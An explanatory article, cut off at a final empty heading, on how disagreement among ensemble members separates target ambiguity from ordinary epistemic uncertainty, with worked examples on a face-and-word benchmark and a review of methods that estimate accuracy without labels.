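# Telling target ambiguity apart from ordinary epistemic uncertainty in ensemble disagreement

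## What does it mean for an ensemble to disagree, or for a target to be ambiguous?

In machine learning, an ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually on the same data. Engineers use ensembles because the average of the models' predictions tends to be more accurate than any one model's prediction, and because the spread among the predictions gives a rough warning of when the average is less trustworthy. If five models that all did well in training give five different answers to a new question, at least four of the answers are wrong.

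That inference assumes that the question has exactly one right answer, which is usually true. A photograph shows either a cat or a dog, and models that disagree about it have not learned enough about cats. The *target function* is the mapping from inputs to correct outputs that training should produce, and *ordinary epistemic uncertainty* is ignorance about a target function that is itself definite. Sometimes, though, there is *target ambiguity*, meaning that the training data and the instructions leave more than one function as an acceptable reading of what someone asked for. Two models can then give opposite answers although neither has made a mistake that the training data could expose. Resolving the ambiguity takes input from the *principal*, the person or body that sets the task and whose intention determines what counts as correct, rather than more data of the same kind.

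### A running example

HappyFaces is a public benchmark of face images, each with a word printed across it. In the labelled training images, every smiling face has the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face has the word SAD. A neural network can therefore score perfectly on these images by learning either to recognise smiles or to read the words. Researchers call this *underspecification*, meaning that the data and the training procedure allow several different functions that score equally well.

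The test images contain all four combinations of face and word in equal numbers, so half of them are mixed, with a smile behind the word SAD or a glum face behind HAPPY. A perfect emotion classifier and a perfect text classifier give the same label to every training image and opposite labels to every mixed one. It is tempting to say that the emotion classifier is obviously the one somebody wanted. But reading the text in photographs is also a common thing to want from a computer, and nothing in the labelled images counts against it. (The benchmark also supplies unlabelled mixed images, which some methods use to produce both classifiers on purpose.)

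### Measuring disagreement

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) gave what became the standard recipe for neural networks. A *deep ensemble* consists of several networks, five by default, each trained on the whole training set from its own random starting weights and with the examples in its own random order. The ensemble's prediction is the plain average of the members' probabilities. An older technique trains each member on a random resample of the data, which contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. In the paper's experiments, resampling made the ensemble worse. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the top label was wrong for 22.2% of images with one network and 19.1% with five.

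The same researchers trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and then tested it on letters. Its members disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit, and agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. No digit is the correct label for a letter, so agreement among the members is poor evidence that a correct label exists. Similarly, if printed words are easier to learn than smiles in HappyFaces, all five networks may learn to classify faces by the words, and they will then agree on every mixed face.

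The simpler of the two common measures of disagreement is the *disagreement rate*. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) defines it for two models as the probability that they give different labels to an input drawn at random. Computing it does not require the correct labels. On a single input it is either 0 or 1, and over the HappyFaces test images the two perfect classifiers have a rate of one half.

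The other measure uses the probabilities behind the labels. It rests on entropy, a measure of how spread out a prediction is. For a model that gives probability p to "happy" and 1 − p to "sad", the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 at p = 0.5. The *mutual-information score* is the entropy of the members' average prediction minus the average of the members' own entropies. Take a smiling face marked SAD, and suppose that model A has learned expressions and gives "happy" a probability of 0.9, while model B has learned words and gives it 0.1. The average is 0.5, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is 0.47 bits. The score is therefore 0.53 bits. The table sets this case beside two others.

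| Probability of "happy" from A and B | Different labels? | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual-information score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.10 | yes | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.51 and 0.49 | yes | 1.00 | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| 0.95 and 0.55 | no | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.17 |

Either measure can show disagreement when the other shows little or none. In the second row the labels differ although the predictions are almost identical, and in the third the labels match although the predictions are some way apart. If you choose a member at random and draw a label from its probabilities, the mutual-information score is the amount of information that the label gives, on average, about which member it came from. Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors add up each member's divergence from the average prediction, and this sum equals the mutual-information score multiplied by the number of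 members.

### Chance and ignorance

Shaker and Hüllermeier (2021), in *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, attach a meaning to each of these quantities. The entropy of the average stands for total uncertainty. The average entropy stands for *aleatoric uncertainty*, the randomness in the outcome that would remain for a perfect predictor given the same input; their stock example is a coin flip. The difference between the two, which is the mutual-information score, stands for *epistemic uncertainty*, the part due to lack of knowledge. (They weight each member by how well it fits the training data. Two HappyFaces classifiers that fit equally well get equal weight.)

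The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the first two rows of the table, so a user who sees only the average cannot tell them apart. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) compare the two situations to a patient with several doctors. In one, every doctor is too unsure to make a diagnosis. In the other, the doctors make confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The patient should be uncertain in both cases, but the sensible next step would be different.

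The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is not entirely firm. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, yet someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses this example to argue that the distinction is only meaningful within a chosen model of the situation. Heiss and his co-authors give the more practical example of predicting whether a house will sell within a month. With only price and floor area as inputs, there is a lot of apparent randomness, and much of it goes away when location is added.

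HappyFaces exposes a different weakness, in the textbook description of epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data will remove. After a million more training images, all with matching faces and words, the emotion classifier and the text classifier would still fit the data equally well. The added images would therefore not reduce the uncertainty about an image whose face and word conflict. That uncertainty is not chance either, since each classifier gives the image a definite label.

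### What would settle it?

It is more useful, then, to sort uncertainty by what would remove it. There are five cases, and a variant of HappyFaces illustrates each.

1. Nothing would settle it. A photograph is so blurred that neither the mouth nor the word is legible. A perfect predictor who had only this image would still get it wrong half the time. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty.

2. More data of the same kind would settle it. A network has learned to recognise smiles but has met few men with beards, and it gets some of them wrong. Further images from the same source will correct it. This is *sample-reducible* uncertainty.

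3. Data from elsewhere would settle it. Suppose the principal has stated the target exactly: whether the person in the picture reported feeling happy that day. In the training images the smile, the word and the report always go together. Which of the two goes with the report when smile and word conflict is a plain matter of fact, but the source of the training images never produces such a picture. Somebody has to photograph people under the wrong word and ask them how they feel. This is *mechanism-reducible* uncertainty.

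4. A word from the principal about what was already meant would settle it. The principal wanted an expression reader all along and would say so if asked, but never wrote it down. This is *unidentified intent*.

5. A decision that the principal has not yet made would settle it. The principal asked for the happy pictures in a photo library, never imagined a smiling face marked SAD, and on being shown one has no answer ready. This is *unsettled intent*.

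Target ambiguity has two forms, unidentified intent and unsettled intent. Sample-reducible and mechanism-reducible uncertainty are both ordinary epistemic uncertainty, because the target is definite and only knowledge is lacking. One image can involve several of the five cases at once, such as a blurred picture of a bearded man with a word that might or might not matter.

The first three cases come from *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026), which argues that calling an uncertainty reducible makes no sense without saying which ways of gathering data are available. The fourth comes from work on language models. Earlier classifiers had one fixed task, whereas the task a chatbot's user has in mind is unknown at the start of a conversation. *Position* (2025), a paper on uncertainty in language-model agents, treats this as a separate form of uncertainty. *Specification-Aware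 Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues, 2026) calls it *specification uncertainty* and defines it as the expected fall in the best achievable risk (the average loss of an ideal predictor) if the intent behind an input were revealed. One of the paper's examples is the prompt "Who won the race?", where the user has a particular race in mind. The definition presupposes that a true intent exists but is hidden, so it doesn't cover unsettled intent, where there is nothing yet to reveal.

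Vashurin and his co-authors count specification uncertainty as aleatoric because many people type the same question and mean different races. To a model that receives only the words, the correct answer varies from user to user as if at random, and every member of a good ensemble can learn the same probabilities. The average entropy is then high and the mutual-information score close to zero. In HappyFaces, by contrast, the principal's intention is the same for every picture but unknown across the whole dataset, and it shows up, if at all, as members that have learned different functions. So uncertainty about unidentified intent can be aleatoric or epistemic, depending on whether the intention varies between inputs or holds for the whole task.

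### Why labels cannot separate a fact from an intention

A classifier that learns only from labels cannot distinguish mechanism-reducible uncertainty from unidentified intent, even though the two sound very different when described in words. A construction by Young shows why.

In a simple example, inputs are of type 0 or type 1, and every training example is of type 0, with a fair coin flip as its label. The task is to predict the labels of type 1 inputs, which are all fixed by a hidden bit J that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The training examples carry no information about J, so even a million of them leave one full bit of uncertainty about the prediction. None of this uncertainty is aleatoric, since anyone who knew J would predict perfectly. A single labelled example of type 1 would remove all of it by revealing J.

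The calculation is the same whatever J stands for. Suppose the inputs of type 1 are mixed faces, such as a smiling face marked SAD. J might record whether people's reported moods match their smiles or the words in front of them, which is a fact about people. Or it might record whether the principal meant expressions or text, which is an intention. If the smiling face marked SAD is then labelled "happy", the label gives information about moods in the first case and about what the principal wanted in the second. The classifier receives the same image and label either way, and its weights change in the same way. A single label combines information about a fact and an intention, and no number of further labels can separate the two.

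In information-theoretic terms, unidentified intent seems to be a special case of needing data from elsewhere, because an intention is a fact about the principal. The distinction still matters for deciding where to look for that data. A principal who wants to predict reported moods may not know how people feel behind a misleading word and can only guess if asked, whereas one who meant expressions can settle every mixed face at once by saying so in a sentence.

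The objection is weaker when the principal's intent is unsettled, because there is then no fact about the principal to find. Labels will also hide that the intent is unsettled. If the principal gives the mixed faces to a single assistant who always labels by the smile, the labels will look the same as if expressions had been the target from the start. If three assistants follow three different rules, their labels on the mixed faces will conflict, and a classifier will fit the conflict as random noise.

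## Why do networks trained on the same data disagree?

Networks in an ensemble can disagree even when the intended target is clear. Their labels may conflict because two doctors read the same scan differently or a tired annotator clicked the wrong button. Disagreement can also come from a small dataset, random initialization, a model too simple for its task, or inputs unlike the training data.

### Few data and noisy labels

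Suppose that the correct label for some input is A, but annotators write A only 60% of the time and B the other 40%. Each member of an ensemble gets its own five labels for this input and learns whichever label is in the majority. The probability that a member learns A is

10(0.6)³(0.4)² + 5(0.6)⁴(0.4) + (0.6)⁵ ≈ 0.683.

Two members disagree if one learns A and the other learns B, which has a probability of 2 × 0.683 × 0.317, or about 43%. With 101 labels each, a member learns B only about 2% of the time, and two members disagree about 4% of the time, even though the annotators are just as unreliable as before. The extra labels also reduce disagreement if each member reports the proportion of As it saw instead of the majority. In a large ensemble, the mutual-information score then falls from about 0.17 bits to 0.007 bits.

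In this example each member had its own labels, but the members of a deep ensemble normally share one training set. If they all get the same five labels, they all learn the same majority label and never disagree about this input. The majority is still B 32% of the time, and in those cases every member is wrong.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how much the choice of training sample matters. They trained small networks on nine chemistry datasets, each network on its own random resample of the training set. Depending on the dataset, two such networks differed in accuracy by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but they gave different labels to 8.0% to 21.8% of the test molecules. Averaging five networks that shared a resample and differed in seed didn't reliably reduce the number of labels that changed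 from one resample to the next, whereas averaging five networks that each had their own resample cut it by 40% to 54% on every dataset. So the spread among seeds is a poor guide to how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data.

Whether noisier labels raise the mutual-information score depends on the learner. In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) randomly changed the labels of between 1% and 75% of the examples in a small classification task. The score rose slightly for a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees. For an ensemble of neural networks, it stayed very low at every noise level, although these networks also trained on different resamples. Perhaps there were enough examples for the noise to average out, as it does with 101 labels, but the experiment did not test this. In similar experiments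 on two image collections, *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that the uncertainty estimates depended much more on the type of network than on the collection.

### Starting weights and other random choices

Two networks trained on the same noise-free data usually learn different functions because they start from different random weights. Young derives exactly how much disagreement this causes in a linear model with more weights than training examples.

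A two-weight version of HappyFaces is enough to see how it works. Let the face be +1 if it smiles and −1 if it doesn't, and let the word be +1 for HAPPY and −1 for SAD. The model computes the score

w₁ × face + w₂ × word

and answers "happy" if the score is positive. The only training example is a smiling face marked HAPPY, or (1, 1), with a target score of 1. (A glum face marked SAD is its mirror image and would add no information.)

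Gradient descent, the standard way to train such a model, adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the error. Since both inputs are 1 in the training example, each step changes w₁ and w₂ by the same amount. Training ends when w₁ + w₂ = 1, with the difference w₁ − w₂ unchanged from the start. For a smiling face marked SAD, or (1, −1), the model's score is w₁ − w₂, which depends only on the random starting weights.

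If the starting weights are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation α, the variance of this score across the ensemble is 2α². Raising α from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the variance by 100, from 0.02 to 2, even though α has nothing to do with faces, the data are identical, and every member fits the training example perfectly.

Young's general formula for the variance at a query x is

α² ‖Px‖²,

where Px is the part of x at right angles to all the training inputs and ‖Px‖² is its squared length. The mixed face (1, −1) is entirely at right angles to (1, 1) and has a squared length of 2. For a matching face Px is zero, so the members agree.

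Rescaling the starting weights changes the variance of the scores but not the disagreement rate. At either value of α, half of the members give the mixed face a positive score and half give it a negative one, so two members disagree on its label half the time.

Young checked the formula on a model with 60 weights and 20 training examples, using ensembles of 256 members and 11 starting scales from about 0.03 to 10. The measured variance had a median error of 1.9% relative to the formula. This confirms the algebra and says little about deep networks, which are not linear and which engineers often stop training early. (Young also proves that under a different training regime the disagreement vanishes while the uncertainty remains.)

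Suppose the true weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation τ. An ideal reasoner who knew this would have a variance of τ²‖Px‖² at the query. The ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times this value, so it is correct only if α happens to equal τ. But both variances are proportional to ‖Px‖², so in this linear setting an ensemble can correctly rank inputs by how uncertain their predictions are, even though the size of its disagreement is arbitrary.

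Other training choices also affect the spread. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate, dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and note that engineers usually choose these without considering ensemble diversity. The amount of training data matters too. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026), the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 1.59 percentage points with 20% of the data and 0.73 with half of it, while four seeds on all the data scored between 86.8% and 86.9%. The figures for the smaller datasets are rough because each comes from only two seeds.

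Varying either the starting weights or the order of the data seems to produce most of the variation that comes from varying both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the standard deviation of the final loss for small language models. It was 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, 0.0072 when only the order of the data varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105. These estimates are imprecise because each comes from only five models. A developer who fixes the starting weights and shuffles the data will probably still get a varied ensemble.

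Language models usually generate text by random sampling, so a single model can also disagree with itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured this for a procedure that labels practice problems by difficulty, based on 32 sampled answers. It defined disagreement as one minus the overlap between two sets of labelled problems. Disagreement was 0.249 between models trained with different seeds and 0.202, or 81% as much, between repeated runs of the procedure on a single model. Without the single-model measurement, one could easily have attributed the whole 0.249 to training.

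### Models that cannot represent the target

Ensemble members can keep disagreeing despite more data and better training if none of them can represent the correct function. Suppose a room is comfortable between 18 and 24 degrees, the rooms in the data are evenly spread between 12 and 30, and each ensemble member may use only one threshold. "Comfortable above 18" and "comfortable below 24" are each right for two-thirds of the rooms, and no single threshold does better. If one member learns the first rule and another learns the second, they will disagree about every room colder than 18 or warmer than 24, which is two-thirds of the total, however many rooms they train on. The target is definite and there is no noise, and allowing a second threshold would end the disagreement.

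If all the members learn "comfortable above 18", though, they agree everywhere and are all wrong about the hot rooms. Shared errors like this are the more worrying result of a restricted model because they don't show up in the disagreement score.

Errors that all members share can even look like noise in the data. Suppose the true relationship is y = x², with no noise and x spread evenly between −1 and 1, and every member fits a straight line. With plenty of data, they all learn the same flat line at y = 1/3. At x = 1 this is wrong by 2/3, yet the members do not disagree at all. If each member also estimates the noise in the data, its estimate will include this misfit, as noise with a standard deviation of about 0.3. *Position: Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete* (2025) demonstrates the same mistake in a deep ensemble, using a regression example with almost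 no real noise. The ensemble overestimated aleatoric uncertainty and underestimated epistemic uncertainty. One source of such errors is regularisation, a group of techniques that keep a network's function simple.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) takes a particular measure of how unrealistic an ensemble's predictions are and proves that it is the sum of the members' average entropy, the mutual-information score and a bias term. The bias term, which is the missing quantity, is a divergence between the ensemble's average prediction and the true probabilities.

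Suppose the true probability that a face is "happy" is 0.1. If one member gives 0.9 and the other gives 0.1, the mutual-information score is again 0.53 bits, and the bias is 0.74 bits. If both give 0.9, the score drops to zero because the members agree, but the bias rises to 2.54 bits because the ensemble's prediction is further from the truth. The entropy and the mutual-information score can be computed from the predictions alone, but computing the bias requires the true probabilities, which the user of an ensemble doesn't have.

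### Inputs unlike the training data

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and the inputs it is now given. The *support* is the region that training data can come from. Training constrains a network's predictions inside the support, but outside it they depend more on the network's architecture and on random variation in training.

The best-known demonstration is by D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies were almost equally accurate on held-out ImageNet photographs, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. In one stress test, on heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the mean fell to 19.7% and the standard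 deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

ObjectNet, another of the stress tests, consists of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. Two copies gave different labels to 50.9% of these photographs, compared with 24.5% for ImageNet photographs of the same kinds of object and 16.0% for ImageNet as a whole. The target is not ambiguous here, since a chair lying on its side is still a chair. A disagreement rate of about one half, as in HappyFaces, can therefore come from ordinary epistemic uncertainty.

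Two copies agreed on 49.1% of the ObjectNet photographs, but their mean accuracy was 25.9%. Both could have been right on at most 25.9% of the photographs, so they must have agreed on a wrong label for at least 23%.

The team found similar effects in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ten versions that differed only in their random weights at the start of the final stage of training. Accuracy varied more between versions on a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Two of the versions gave probabilities that were nearly identical in reliability on each of the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

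Underspecification also occurs outside neural networks. D'Amour and his co-authors fitted a simple epidemic model to data from the early weeks, when infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Here β is the transmission rate and D is the average length of an infection in days. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, but also if β is 0.7 and D is 2, so both pairs fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 30% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and under 5% in the second. Which pair the fitting procedure returns depends on where it starts. Two fits can therefore disagree about the size of the peak, which is a future fact that doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

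Stress-test scores show that models differ, but they don't always show what each has learned. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) describes a test that shows both. Networks learn to classify sequences of brackets from examples that fit two rules equally well. One rule is that the brackets nest properly, and the other is that there are equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The test sequences have equal numbers but do not nest. A network that rejects all of them has followed the nesting rule, and one that accepts them all has followed the counting rule. An experimenter can only design such a test after thinking of both rules.

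Disagreement would at least be a good warning of error if it reliably increased as inputs became less familiar. It does increase in Young's linear model, where doubling the part of an input that lies outside the data doubles the standard deviation of the predictions, but this relationship is less dependable in deep networks. In *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, Vakalis (2026) studied world models, networks that predict how an environment will respond to actions, using a simulated running robot called Cheetah. Vakalis tested whether five predictors with a shared, fixed image encoder and different seeds disagreed most about the futures they predicted worst.

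Disagreement tracked error when the robot's actions came from a controller carrying out the task, which kept the situations near the training data. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.678, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. When the actions were random, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.080, so disagreement was useless for ranking errors in the situations where a warning would have been most valuable. A follow-up experiment varied the starting situation and the later actions separately, and the correlation weakened as either one moved away from the training data.

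An obvious fix is to add a second warning signal that measures how far an input is from the training data. This slightly improved the ranking of errors for the original five predictors. Vakalis then applied the same combined score, without adjustment, to two other kinds of world model. Disagreement alone had a correlation with error of 0.776 for one and 0.417 for the other, compared with 0.756 and 0.388 for the combined score. Disagreement was therefore still informative for these models, but adding the second signal slightly weakened the correlation. The evidence comes from one simulated task with predictions five steps ahead, and it does not explain why the correlation collapsed under random actions.

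### Can the score reveal its cause?

Disagreement between two ensemble members shows that the training procedure did not determine the prediction, but the cause cannot be inferred from the score. A disagreement rate of around one half can come from five noisy labels, random starting weights or photographs of chairs lying on their sides, and it also occurs on HappyFaces.

Narrowing down the cause requires changing part of the training and measuring the disagreement again. If more labels for the same inputs reduce it, noisy or scarce labels probably caused it. If it disappears when the ensemble members can represent more complex functions, the original models were too simple. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) uses a more controlled version of this approach, replacing between 10% and 50% of the training labels at random and comparing how fast the epistemic and aleatoric estimates rise. These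 experiments can't reveal errors that every member shares, because those errors produce no disagreement.

Finding the cause of the disagreement would not settle what the principal wanted. In the two-weight version of HappyFaces, the starting weights fully explain the disagreement about mixed faces, whether the principal meant expressions, meant text or had never considered the question. The split among members also depends on how the starting weights are distributed, so an even split does not mean that each reading has a 50% chance of being the intended one. If the word's starting weight is centred on 1 instead of 0, with α still at 0.1, practically every member will label the smiling face marked SAD as "sad". They will fit the training data as well as before, but the data still do not determine which label was intended.

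## How can disagreement estimate accuracy without labels?

A disagreement score can sometimes predict how often the members of an ensemble are wrong, even though it does not show why they disagree. This is useful because labels are often the expensive part of a test. A hospital with a new scanner soon has plenty of scans, but doctors must label them before it can count a network's mistakes. If two networks disagreed exactly as often as they made mistakes, the hospital could estimate the error rate without waiting for the labels.

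The rate at which two networks disagree doesn't have to match their error rate. If each misclassifies 20% of the test images, they may never disagree when they make the same mistakes, but they disagree on 40% when their mistakes fall on different images. In 2020, Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that for networks trained on separate datasets, the disagreement rate tends to be close to the error rate, which is 20% in this example. Jiang and colleagues then found that the two rates nearly match even for networks that share a training set and differ only in their random seed. They call this match the *generalisation disagreement equality*, and they proved that it holds on average whenever the ensemble is calibrated.

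### The proof for two labels

*Calibration* is the property that predictions made with probability q are correct a fraction q of the time. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days to which she gives an 80% chance of rain. In the proof, each member votes for one label, and the ensemble's probability for a label is the share of members that vote for it. *Class-wise calibration* requires that, for every label k and every share q,

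P(correct label is k | a share q of members votes for k) = q.

Take 100 images for which exactly 80% of a large ensemble votes "happy" and 20% votes "sad".

1. Draw two members at random. They disagree if the first votes "happy" and the second "sad", or the reverse, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.
2. If the ensemble is calibrated, "happy" is the correct label for 80 of the images and "sad" for the other 20.
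3. On the 80 happy images, a random member is wrong with probability 0.2, which gives 16 expected errors. On the 20 sad images it is wrong with probability 0.8, which gives another 16. The expected error rate is 32 in 100, the same as the disagreement rate.

For a general share q, the disagreement rate is 2q(1 − q), and the error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q, which is the same. Every image belongs to a group with some value of q, so averaging over the groups extends the result to the whole test set. The two rates match because the correct labels within each group are split in the same proportions as the votes, so comparing a member with the correct labels is statistically like comparing it with another member.

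The equality does not hold for individual images. In this group, the error rate is 0.2 on each happy image and 0.8 on each sad one, while the disagreement rate is 0.32 on both. The average error rate equals the disagreement rate only because the group contains 80 happy images and 20 sad ones. The 32% is the error rate of an average member, not of the whole ensemble. A majority vote would label all 100 images "happy" and be wrong about 20.

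### The original experiments

In 2021, Jiang and colleagues tested the equality between error and disagreement on small photographs of objects and house numbers. In one experiment, they trained sets of 100 networks on 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, and varied one or more sources of randomness between runs. The last column of the table shows how far the ensemble was from calibration, summed over all ten labels. Jiang and colleagues proved that the gap between error and disagreement cannot exceed this number.

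| What differed between runs | Average error | Average disagreement | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

Disagreement was within about one percentage point of the error when the networks were trained on different data, and within about three when they shared a training set. Networks trained on the same data share some of the mistakes it causes, which may be why their disagreement was too low. Disagreement also followed small changes in the error across networks of different widths, depths and batch sizes.

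The theory does not fully explain these results. A single pair of networks usually gave a good estimate, even though ensembles of two were badly calibrated, with calibration errors above 0.4. The proven limit was also loose, at about 10 percentage points when the actual gap was three.

The same team used PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. Networks pretrained on ImageNet approximately satisfied the equality for most combinations of training style and test style. The three exceptions were networks trained on photographs and tested on cartoons or sketches, and networks trained on sketches and tested on photographs.

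The equality between disagreement and error did not hold for the ImageNet classifiers of D'Amour et al. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their disagreement rate was 16.0%, well below their average error of 24.1%. On ObjectNet, the equality would have put their accuracy at about 49%, but it was 26%.

### Can anyone check the calibration condition?

In the main published criticism, *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out that the argument is circular. To know that disagreement equals error on a new set of images, you must know that the ensemble is calibrated on those images. Measuring calibration requires their labels, but with the labels you can count the errors directly. Jiang et al. accept this in the published version of their paper, and add that calibration may be a safe assumption when the test images resemble the training images.

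Without calibration, the estimated error rate can be much too low. In an example from the note, label A is correct 70% of the time, but the ensemble gives it a probability of only 20%. Two members still disagree 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of the time, as in the calibrated example above, but the average error rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%.

Kirsch and Gal also tested whether calibration is stable. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 images and on a related collection that includes shrunken ImageNet photographs. On both, calibration got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was worse overall on the related collection. The calibration condition is therefore least reliable where a warning would matter most. Test error still rose almost linearly with disagreement, so the empirical pattern seems to be real, but calibration does not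 explain all of it.

The note also points out that the proof doesn't depend on having several networks. The equality would also hold for a single calibrated network that gives "happy" a probability of 0.8, if you drew two labels at random from its probabilities and compared them. The equality is therefore about total uncertainty, and it doesn't distinguish networks that contradict each other from a single network that is unsure.

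### Agreement-on-the-line

A second method replaces the equality with a pattern across many networks. Researchers had already found that, for many kinds of distribution shift, a network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on new ones almost exactly. If you plot the two accuracies against each other for many networks, the points fall on a straight line. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement between pairs of networks, which can be plotted without labels for the new images, often falls on nearly the same line.

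The lines are straight only after a change of scale. Each accuracy x becomes Φ⁻¹(x), the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability x. The relationship is then

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new images) = a × Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar images) + b,

and the same slope a and intercept b apply, approximately, when agreement takes the place of accuracy. The method has four steps.

1. Run a collection of networks on both sets of images and record how often each pair agrees on each set.
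2. Fit a line to these agreement rates to find a and b.
3. Check that the points lie close to the line. If they do not, the estimates are unreliable.
4. Put a network's measured accuracy on familiar images into the formula.

For example, on ImageNetV2, a later attempt to recreate ImageNet by the same procedure, the agreement line has a = 0.972 and b = −0.274. For a network with 76% accuracy on ImageNet, Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.706, so the formula gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412, which corresponds to an accuracy of 66%. The line fitted to the real accuracies, with a = 0.946 and b = −0.309, gives 64%.

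Unlike the earlier result, this does not require calibration or networks of the same design. It works even with successive snapshots of a single training run. But Baek et al. do not prove that it should work, and it seems to be specific to neural networks. For random forests and several other kinds of model, agreement can fall on a different line from accuracy.

It also failed on two of the eight shifts studied most closely. These were Camelyon17 (tissue images from a hospital that supplied no training data) and iWildCam (wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations). Neither accuracy nor agreement followed a straight line on either shift, so the check in step 3 would have given a warning.

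### When does the line hold?

Later evidence on the role of calibration is mixed. *Beyond Top-Class Agreement* (Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick, 2023) tested 19 networks on CIFAR images with artificial corruptions such as blur and fog. Agreement and accuracy followed a line less closely on the kinds of corruption where the networks were worse calibrated. This is a correlation, and heavier corruption may have caused both the worse calibration and the looser fit.

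The largest comparison so far is *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), which covers 1,444 trained networks, 29 test collections and ten methods of predicting performance without labels. *ODP-Bench* scores each method by how well it ranks the networks from worst to best, with a rank correlation of 1 for a perfect ranking. The agreement-based method, which uses the line, scored 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet objects. It scored 0.979 on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells from new experimental batches. Calibration had broken down on both collections, and more severely on RxRx1, where the ranking was better. Yu and colleagues conclude that the method does not necessarily depend on calibration.

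This is consistent with the proof. Calibration guarantees that the raw disagreement rate equals the error rate, but the line method doesn't assume this. The table lists Baek's measurements of both methods beside the rankings from *ODP-Bench*, which used different networks.

| Test images | Average miss, raw disagreement | Average miss, line method | Rank correlation, line method |
|---|---|---|---|
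| ImageNetV2 | 6.7 points | 2.1 points | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 9.0 points | 1.3 points | 0.859 |
| RxRx1 | 8.7 points | 0.3 points | 0.979 |
| iWildCam | 7.4 points | 5.0 points | 0.508 |
| Camelyon17 | 6.8 points | 5.5 points | −0.637 |

On RxRx1, the line method was nearly exact, while the raw disagreement rate missed the true accuracy by almost nine percentage points, as one might expect where calibration fails. A good ranking is also a weaker result than a good estimate, because a method that put every network's accuracy 20 points too low would still rank the networks perfectly.

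The results were much worse on three datasets in which an irrelevant feature usually accompanies the label during training. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds in the training images appear against water, but the test images show them on land. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, most blond people in the training images are women, but the test images show blond men. CheXpert consists of chest X-rays, and the test group is women who are ill. The line method's rank correlations were 0.473 on Waterbirds, 0.162 on CelebA and −0.530 on CheXpert.

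Yu and his co-authors suspect that networks confidently follow the irrelevant feature. On CelebA, for example, networks tend to be confident that a blond man is not blond. To test whether small subgroups alone caused the problem, the team also ranked networks on each PACS category separately. The PACS categories have no such misleading feature, and the correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.92. These three collections are the closest in the benchmark to HappyFaces. Their targets are definite, so estimation can fail in this way even when the target is unambiguous.

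### Why no method works for every shift

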